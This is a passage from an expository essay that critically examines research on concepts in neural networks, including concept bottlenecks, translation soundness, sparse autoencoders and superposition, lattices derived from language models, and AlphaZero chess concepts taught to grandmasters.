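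A translation can be sound even when a model's labels are wrong. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model whose score labelled "unum" is high for zeros and whose score labelled "nulla" is high for ones. Translating "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one" passes the test, and the user agrees with the model about which numerals are even. Anyone who read the Latin labels would still be misled. Correcting the labels requires comparing each score with the user's own concepts, so somebody has to know what those concepts apply to.

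### How much of Goguen's theory remains

If the set of sentences and the set of objects are both fixed, the definition of a concept is the same as Wille's. Goguen also allowed the vocabulary to change, which meant converting records as well as translating sentences, as with the two wildlife charities.

Barbiero and colleagues still require translation to preserve truth, but they drop the conversion. Their two vocabularies describe the same objects, so English and Latin are two sets of columns in one table. This is enough to detect some real mismatches. For example, among Goguen's three waterways, no French word or combination of French words applies to just the Mississippi and the Ohio, so "river" correctly has no sound translation.

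A test that starts from shared objects is not enough when the model and the user divide up the world differently, because it assumes that their objects have already been matched. A model may receive a photograph of a whole flock while the user thinks about single birds. Someone must then decide which part of the photograph corresponds to which bird, and a mistake in this conversion is like leaving the bats out of the German charity's records. Goguen's condition applies to the conversion as well as to the words.

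### From a set to a probability

A trained model can rarely classify objects as red with certainty, so Barbiero and colleagues replace set membership with a probability. If M is the set of red objects, the model's score for an object is the probability that the object belongs to M. They identify these scores with the ones in a concept bottleneck model.

As with the scores for "red belly", a probability of membership differs from a degree of membership, and the two combine differently. If a tomato seen in poor light has a 0.9 chance of being red, the chance that it is both red and not red is zero. If the tomato is clearly an orangey red that people would call red to degree 0.9, the usual fuzzy rule makes it "red and not red" to degree 0.1.

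The probabilities in this definition apply to a set with a sharp boundary, so they can't represent borderline cases such as bookends. Barbiero and colleagues also allow a concept such as "red intensity" to have a range of values, each with its own probability. This is better because it separates degree from uncertainty, but an intensity is no longer a set of objects paired with sentences.

The pairing has little effect after this step. A network can learn a score for any set of objects, including the set containing the red 1 and the 0 in another colour, which share no sentence in the table and so don't form a concept. The formula for the probability doesn't exclude such a set.

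### What the theorem saves

To be certain that a user and a model always agree, someone would have to check every possible input. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible pictures of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, which is too many for anyone to check. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is much larger, around 10^80, although Barbiero and colleagues write that the number of pictures exceeds it.

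Their theorem is that checking takes fewer steps than the size of the input would suggest if, and only if, these conditions hold:

- There are fewer concepts than input features, and the concepts keep all the information about the answer.
- Once the concepts are known, the input adds nothing more about the answer.
- The translation is sound for every concept and for the answer.

The proof that these conditions are enough relies on counting the combinations of concept values. K yes-or-no concepts have at most 2^K combinations to check, so ten concepts need at most 1,024 checks. This count doesn't cover concepts with more than two values, although the theorem allows them. The number of combinations can also be too large to check. The 112 bird attributes have about 5 × 10^33, more than the black-and-white picture has. Barbiero and colleagues therefore recommend models in which each answer depends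 on only a few concepts, since an answer that depends on three yes-or-no concepts needs at most eight checks.

The "only if" part is less convincing because the proof assumes that the user must go through the combinations one by one. Someone who knows beforehand that a model adds up 100 weighted pixels can use 101 pictures, one blank and one for each pixel, to work out every weight without any concepts.

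More seriously, the count covers only the step from concepts to answer. Suppose the user has confirmed that she and the model agree about every combination of "red" and "one". They will then agree on the answer for every picture to which the model assigns the right concepts. She still doesn't know whether the model assigns them correctly, and checking that for every picture would take as long as before. Saralajew and colleagues found that their bird models went wrong at this step, using heads to predict tails. The bird example also fails the condition about information, because the attributes recorded for a photograph often don't identify the species.

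### Which patterns of reasoning a user can follow

A user might know every concept and still be unable to follow how a model combines them. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a condition on the form of the model. Its example is a model that tends to output "yes" when exactly one of two attributes is present. A student who can think only in weighted totals can't reproduce this, for the same reason that no flat boundary separates the "matched" birds from the rest. A researcher who can also add a correction for cases with both attributes can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

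Their paper restates interpretability as four symmetries, things that must stay the same under certain changes. One of these is the test for sound translations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that the theory doesn't specify how breaking a symmetry causes existing methods to fail in practice. It also warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only for structure that matches human concepts and miss other structure that affects what the model does. This second objection seems right for anyone investigating an unfamiliar model, but it matters less for an engineer who is building a new one and can choose what it depends on.

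### Meaning as whatever raises a score

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, moved further from Goguen. They consider a user with a fixed vocabulary, a way of giving each word a value, and limited time to think. Such a user can interpret a model on three premises:

- The model agrees with her about the meaning of each concept.
- The model's output depends only on those concepts, so fixing them fixes the output.
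- The model combines the concepts only in ways she can follow.

The new idea is in their account of meaning. If c(z) is the user's score for how far a word applies to an object z, the word's meaning is the set of changes g that raise the score:

c(z) < c(g(z)) for every z

Enlarging an apple, for example, raises its score for "size". A model agrees with the user about "size" if every change that raises the user's score also raises the model's. The specific numbers are arbitrary, since a user could measure in inches or centimetres.

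This can distinguish concepts that apply to the same things. Imagining that an animal is given a heart but no kidneys raises the value of "has a heart" but not of "has kidneys". As with Carnap's possible states of the world, the two concepts differ only in cases that don't exist.

It can even separate "equilateral" from "equiangular", provided that the scores have degrees. Suppose one score is the shortest side of a triangle divided by the longest, and the other is the smallest angle divided by the largest. Both scores are 1 for exactly the same triangles, but they can move in opposite directions:

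| Angles of the triangle | Score for equal sides | Score for equal angles |
|---|---|---|
| 40°, 40°, 100° | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 35°, 72.5°, 72.5° | 0.60 | 0.48 |

Changing the first triangle into the second makes the sides less nearly equal and the angles more nearly equal. Neither Wille's tables nor Carnap's functions could distinguish these concepts. But Goguen's definition may divide meanings too finely. Two pupils who both define "equilateral" by equal sides, but judge in different ways how close a triangle comes to being equilateral, would count as meaning different things by the word.

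The advantage is also smaller in practice. Engineers seldom have changes to apply, so Barbiero and colleagues let them use pairs of objects from a data set instead, treating the higher-scoring object as a changed version of the other. If two bird attributes have the same yes-or-no labels on every photograph, they give the same pairs, so the pairs cannot be used to distinguish them.

### Scores at the top of the scale

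The condition "for every z" cannot be met if some object already has the highest possible score. An equilateral triangle cannot be made more equilateral, so no change raises the score of every triangle. The set of changes that should be the word's meaning is then empty, and every model automatically counts as agreeing with the user. This happens with every yes-or-no concept that applies to anything, because its members already score 1. Yet an appendix to the paper describes the changes for such concepts as those that turn a non-member into a member, as if the set were not empty.

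The proof in another appendix avoids the problem by considering one object at a time. Any change that raises the user's score for the object must also raise the model's score for it. Since the change can be anything, this means the model must rank one object above another whenever the user does. This requirement is clear and sensible, and should replace the original definition.

It still permits leakage, because it doesn't restrict how the model ranks objects that the user scores equally. For a yes-or-no concept, the model has to score every member above every non-member, but it can rank the members in any order. Its scores for "red" could rank the red birds by species. The output would then depend only on the concept scores, as the second premise requires, but it would still use information unrelated to redness.

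Score-raising changes also don't fit the paper's definition of a symmetry, which is a group of transformations. A group must contain the change that does nothing, which raises no score. It must also contain an inverse for each change, but undoing an enlargement lowers the score for "size". Score-raising changes do meet the requirement that two changes in a row make another change in the group. The practical method needs only the ranking, so this mismatch doesn't harm it, but it weakens the comparison with physics from which the theory takes its name.

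The recipe for building the ranking into a model has a similar gap. The recipe is to find a direction in the model's activations along which the score rises by 1 for every ranked pair. But if a user ranks three pictures from least to most red, and the score rises by 1 from the first to the second and by 1 from the second to the third, then it rises by 2 from the first to the third, not 1. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the pairs are independent. Using only pairs of neighbouring pictures in the ranking would usually fix the gap.

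### Small and round

To show how a user might combine concepts, Barbiero and colleagues take an object that is round to degree 0.9 and small to degree 0.3, and multiply these scores to make it "small and round" to degree 0.27. This conflicts with their claim that only the order of scores has meaning. If a second object scores 0.5 for both words, its product is 0.25, so the first object is the better example of something small and round. Squaring every score for "small" preserves the order of all objects and therefore, on their account, the meaning of "small". But the products become 0.081 and 0.125, which makes the second object the better example.

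Multiplying also fails for the guppy, since it can't make the guppy a better pet fish than it is a pet or a fish. Changing the formula wouldn't be enough, because if the guppy and the wolf have the same scores for "pet" and "fish", the second premise requires a model with only those two concepts to give both animals the same output.

### Experiments on redness and on stories

Some of the experiments test whether existing models rank things as people do. Barbiero and colleagues made progressively redder copies of a handwritten digit and compared them in pairs using CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2, three models that handle both images and text. The models usually disagreed with each other and often got the order wrong. The answers of Moondream2 and Qwen2 also depended on which picture was on the left. Engineers use models like these to label concepts cheaply, so the result is a reason to check such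 labels.

Moondream2 made the most errors, but its activations contained the right order. The researchers stored a series of example images sorted by redness, matched each test image to the nearest one, and ranked the test images accordingly. This exemplar method gave a perfect ranking without retraining. It worked partly because the images differed in only one respect.

Other experiments test the second premise on a scale from 0, where the output responds only to changes in the concepts, to 1, where it responds only to other things. The language model Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8 when the reasoning it wrote out with its answer was treated as the concepts. Steerling-8B is a language model built on about 33,000 concepts with human labels and 101,000 without. When only labelled concepts were used, its score fell below 0.1 once the 500 most active were included. This is good evidence that the output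 depends on concepts, but 500 are too many for a person to follow. Keeping only 16 made the output depend on exactly those 16, but it also worsened the model's predictions.

Finally, the researchers trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 word pieces. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A pure bottleneck had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a second path that carries information outside the concepts, removed most of this difference.

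However, with an unrestricted residual, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect on the next word that it had in the pure bottleneck. In the researchers' own design, the concept part learns as if the residual didn't exist, and the residual learns only to supply what the concepts miss. This design roughly doubled the effect of changing a concept and had the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based models. Turning on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the words that go with them.

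Barbiero and colleagues' experiment shows that an accurate model can include a usable set of controls. This is useful, but narrower than their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Without the residual, their model's perplexity was about as bad as the pure bottleneck's, but the residual makes the output depend on information outside the concepts, which the second premise forbids. A user can predict how changing a concept will shift the next word, but can't tell from the concepts alone which word the model will choose.

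## Concepts found inside trained networks

Most networks have no built-in list of concepts. Anyone who wants to explain such a network has to search its activations for concepts it already uses, which requires some idea of what a concept would look like among thousands of unlabelled numbers.

The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, which matches each concept with a direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out in their survey of research on the inner workings of networks. If h is the list of activations and φ is the direction for BIRD, the product φ · h measures roughly how strongly the network represents birds, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the network's behaviour towards birds or away from them. On the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept works like this, so the activations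 are a weighted sum of directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

On the weak version, only some concepts correspond to directions. This version has good support, because flat boundaries pick out many concepts in many networks, and researchers have changed what language models write by adding a single direction. The strong version has trouble with word order. If a sentence were represented as the sum of one direction each for John, Mary and love, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would have the same representation, since order doesn't affect a sum. To distinguish them, the network would need something more, such as separate directions for John as the lover and John as the loved one.

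### Three topics in two numbers

If each number in a network stood for one concept, finding the concepts would be fairly easy. But single numbers often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have numbers, which forces the directions to overlap. Suppose a tiny network has only two activations and uses these directions for three topics:

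| Topic | Direction |
|---|---|
| birds | (1, 0) |
| music | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| law | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The first number is positive for texts about birds and negative for texts about music or law, so it doesn't stand for any one topic.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to learn such directions from the activations alone. It computes

z = max(0, Wh + b) and ĥ = Dz

Here z lists the strengths of the features and is usually several times longer than h. The columns of D are the features' directions, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

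‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the second favours using few features at a time. Engineers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, without turning any feature off.

Suppose training found the three directions in the table, the rows of W are the same three directions, and b is zero. For a text about birds with h = (2, 0), the three products are 2, −1 and −1. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only the bird feature, at strength 2, which rebuilds h exactly. A text about birdsong, with birds and music each at strength 1, gives h = (0.5, 0.87). The products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are on but at half their proper strength. A text about all three topics gives (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them.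 Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. In a space with thousands of dimensions, directions can be almost at right angles to each other, so the errors are much smaller.

Researchers have used autoencoders to find millions of features in large language models. The features have no names, so a researcher reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and chooses a label, or has a language model do it.

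### What researchers mean by a concept

Researchers who search networks for concepts define the word in different ways. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, identifiable in different contexts, that need not have a natural description in human language. They define a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts the concept and affects the behaviour associated with it. This account is close to Fodor's atomism because it doesn't require a concept to have parts. But Fodor considered only what triggers a symbol, and requiring a feature to affect behaviour adds an element of the view that concepts are abilities. The disjunction problem remains, since a feature for "hawk or bare branch" could meet both conditions. Barez and colleagues are also not quite consistent, because elsewhere they say features represent concepts that humans can interpret.

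Liu and colleagues instead identify concepts with the hidden variables behind a text and give each variable a fixed set of values. Their concepts exist outside the network, as Frege's senses exist outside anyone's head, so it is easy to explain how a network can get one wrong. They also resemble the columns of Wille's tables, since each text has a value for each variable, with no borderline cases. Because humans must be able to understand the values, this definition rules out concepts that only machines have.

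*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, describes concepts as interpretable features that the model uses. A user who can predict the features from the input, and the output from the features, can simulate the model. Whether a feature is a concept therefore depends partly on the user, much as Barbiero and colleagues made interpretability depend on the user. The library offers 15 ways to find concepts, and choosing between them partly means choosing a theory of what a concept is. For example, k-means assigns each activation to the nearest of several averages, and so treats concepts as prototypes with convex regions around them.

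In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant to that task. They test for this by checking whether teaching the concept to another network helps that network with the task, so in practice they treat having a concept as an ability.

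### Whether features are atoms

If a network's concepts were atoms in Fodor's sense, one would hope that an autoencoder could find a feature for each of them. The penalty on features can prevent this when one concept includes another. Suppose a robin's activations are (1, 0) and a penguin's are (1, 1), where the first number stands for being a bird and the second for whatever is peculiar to penguins. Two different pairs of directions rebuild both animals exactly:

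| Directions | Features on for the robin | Features on for the penguin | Penalty for the penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | first, at 1 | first, at 1, and second, at 1 | 2λ |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | first, at 1 | second, at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Training favours the second pair because its penalty is lower. A researcher would probably label the first feature "bird" because it is on for robins, sparrows and so on, but it is off for penguins. This failure is called feature absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may stay off for "short" because a feature for that word has taken over part of its direction. Absorption happens because using one feature where two would be correct lowers the autoencoder's penalty, not because some examples are less typical than others.

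Features can also split when an autoencoder learns a longer list of them. It may replace one feature for "bank" with separate features for investment banks and river banks. This is an improvement, because "bank" expresses two concepts. But other features split into detectors for particular words, and there is no obvious length at which the list contains the network's real concepts and no fragments of them.

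The most direct evidence against treating features as the network's atoms comes from training the same autoencoder repeatedly on the same network's activations, changing only the random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than 50% of the features are the same from one run to the next. Frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a great deal. At most one of two different lists can be the correct list of atoms, and the training gives no way to tell which. Locatello's proof gave a general reason to expect this. A more specific reason is that the mathematics guarantees a unique answer only when the directions are close enough to right angles, and in large language models they probably aren't.

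Some concepts may also need more than one dimension. The days of the week form a cycle, and Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange them in a circle. If Monday is at the top of the circle, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, so the vertical direction alone can't distinguish them. Two numbers are enough to locate every day. An autoencoder could still assign each day its own feature, but the list of features wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday.

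### The case for features

Defenders of autoencoders can accept all this and still argue that features needn't be atoms to be useful. Unlike most single numbers in a network, many features respond to one recognisable thing. Some also affect what the network does. Barez and colleagues recommend testing this by checking that removing a feature removes the concept from the model's answers, that turning the feature on is enough to produce the concept, and that the feature doesn't affect anything else. A feature that passes these tests affects what the network does, even if another run of the autoencoder would have missed it. The researcher also doesn't have to know beforehand what to look for, as the designers of a concept bottleneck do.

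This is a good defence of particular features, but not of the whole list. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on an 18-layer language model and used its features to replace one of the two main kinds of component in every layer. The resulting model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only about half of the test texts. It matched the original exactly on a given text only after the researchers copied some of the original's computations and added corrections for the errors. So the features capture much, but far from all, of what that model does.

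There are two ways to make the list more trustworthy. Some researchers train the language model and the autoencoder together and keep the directions at right angles, so that each list of activations has only one description. This solves the problem, but because it changes the network, the concepts are partly the engineers' work. Liu and colleagues leave the network alone and change the penalty. On their theory, an autoencoder should recover the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. When this logarithm is zero, the concept is certainly present, but an ordinary autoencoder treats zero as absence. They therefore apply the penalty to the probabilities, and report better results than ordinary autoencoders in a test on 113 data sets.

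### Lattices in language models

An autoencoder's features form a flat list, which is one reason general and specific features compete. A lattice can include both general and specific concepts, such as BIRD and PENGUIN. In *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions*, Clark, Lerchner and colleagues (2021) proposed building a lattice on the dimensions that a network learns. They treated a concept as an incomplete description. CANNONBALL, for instance, might specify that something is black, round and heavy but not where it is. They assumed that networks would supply the basic attributes as separate dimensions, which is a large assumption given Locatello's proof.

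Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, avoided it by using words as the attributes. They studied masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. Given "a penguin is an animal that can …", such a model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Xiong and Staab collected these probabilities for many animals and verbs and combined the results for several differently worded sentences. They then put a cross in the table wherever

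(log p − lowest log p) ÷ (highest log p − lowest log p) > α

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. Wille's method turns the crosses into a lattice.

Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

| | fly | swim |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.200 | 0.002 |
| penguin | 0.030 | 0.100 |

The score for flying penguins is about 0.59. With a threshold of 0.5, penguins count as both flying and swimming, and there are two formal concepts, one for both birds and one for the penguin alone. With a threshold of 0.6, penguins count only as swimming, and there are four formal concepts. The threshold affects how many concepts the model seems to have and whether it seems to encode that penguins can't fly.

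Xiong and Staab argue that training a model to fill in missing words implicitly teaches it which things have which attributes, and so teaches it a lattice. The existence of a lattice is weak evidence for this, because any table of things and their attributes has one, even if it is filled in at random. The evidence depends on whether the table's entries are correct. Even a correct table describes the model's answers, not its activations, so it doesn't show that the network uses anything like a lattice to produce them.

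The method does find concepts for which English has no common word, such as birds that swim and hunt. But like Goguen's large river that flows into another river, this concept is new only in lacking a word, and anyone who reads the description understands it.

### Chess concepts that people lacked

A network could also have concepts that nobody can easily describe. Chess is a good place to look for them, because programs play it far better than people do, and people have recorded their own ideas about it for centuries. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) still found that many human chess concepts correspond to something in its activations.

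The match may not extend to everything such programs represent. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from its deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people don't have, or the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

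Schut and colleagues set out to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lacked and to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. To find candidate concepts, they looked for vectors with as few non-zero entries as possible whose dot product with the activations was higher all along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

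They then filtered the candidate vectors twice. For the first filter, the teaching test, they showed another network example positions for a vector and kept the vector if the network got better at playing such positions. For the second, a novelty test, they kept vectors containing information that was present in the activations for AlphaZero's own games but missing from those for human games. They focused on two late layers, where AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than grandmasters' games did.

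In one example, most players would capture with a rook and continue attacking a weakened king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and begins to move its pieces to the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, but they roughly describe this one as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. They first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, give the proportion of positions that each player solved as AlphaZero did:

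| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, from 24% to about 47% on average, but the tests seem to have used few positions. The first three players' scores are consistent with 12 positions per test and the fourth's with 16, which would mean the fourth player got just one more position right.

It is also unclear what the players learned. After studying a series of AlphaZero's slow, surprising moves, they may simply have become more willing to try such moves, without grasping what the positions have in common. Their comments, however, suggest that they understood the plans. Schut and colleagues also say that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with the usual human principles. An atomist might conclude that the grandmasters already had all the parts and learned when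 to use them together. On the ability view, this would still count as learning something new, because knowing when to use an idea is a large part of having the concept.

The study can't show that people could learn every concept AlphaZero has. Its method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction, and the first filter removed any that another network couldn't learn from examples.

### New words for machine concepts

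Schut and colleagues taught with examples because there were no words for what they wanted to teach. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining such words. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume a machine's concept is the same as theirs. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment.

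A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word and train only its list, using examples of better and worse answers. A user can then put the word into an ordinary request. Two of their words express human concepts, the length of an answer and variety among answers, and both changed the model's answers as intended. A third stands for the model's own concept of a good answer.

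Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even though a long description may be able to express the same thing, because relying on descriptions would be clumsy. People could avoid the word "house" by describing a house every time, but they couldn't then easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". New words would be unnecessary if models came to share human concepts as they improved, but Hewitt and colleagues think a model with superhuman abilities will probably have more concepts that people lack. The evidence for convergence doesn't settle this, since it mostly compares models with each other rather than with people.

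The first two words show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. Conveying a machine's concept to a person is harder, because a person can use a word without understanding it. Putnam could talk about elms because botanists knew which trees they were. Similarly, a user could ask for an answer that is good in the model's sense and rely on the model to determine what that means. The word would be useful to her, and on Fodor's view she might even have the concept, since the model would connect her symbol to the right property, but she would understand the model no better than before.

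### Testing whether someone has the concept

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model could teach its concepts in conversation. It would work out what the learner already knows and choose examples just beyond that. They admit this would be hard to evaluate, because the learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two conversations would be alike.

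A definition is not enough to test whether a person has learned a machine's concept. Researchers can't choose a few questions that would reveal misunderstandings, as Mancoridis and colleagues did for familiar concepts, because nobody knows how people tend to misunderstand a concept that no person has had before. Any set of examples also fits many concepts, as Goodman's "grue" showed, so a learner could get every example right and still have learned a slightly different concept from the one the machine uses.

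Better evidence would come from testing players on positions where the concept and its most likely substitutes lead to different moves. For the queen manoeuvre, these would include positions that seem to suit it but in which AlphaZero attacks at once. A player who had learned only to prefer quiet moves would get these wrong. Researchers could also show a second group of grandmasters the same number of AlphaZero's moves, but ones that share no concept. If both groups improved equally, the players would have learned AlphaZero's style rather than a particular concept.

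The definition that Poché and colleagues use suggests a further test, because a person who has the concept should be able to predict both where it is present and what the model will do because of it. The grandmasters only chose moves, but researchers could also show them two new positions and ask in which one AlphaZero's activations point further along the vector. A player who could usually tell, and could also say when the manoeuvre would fail, would probably have the concept even if he had no word for it. But other vectors might separate AlphaZero's preferred lines from its rejected ones equally well. If those vectors gave different answers for the new positions, the researchers would first have to find out which one AlphaZero uses.
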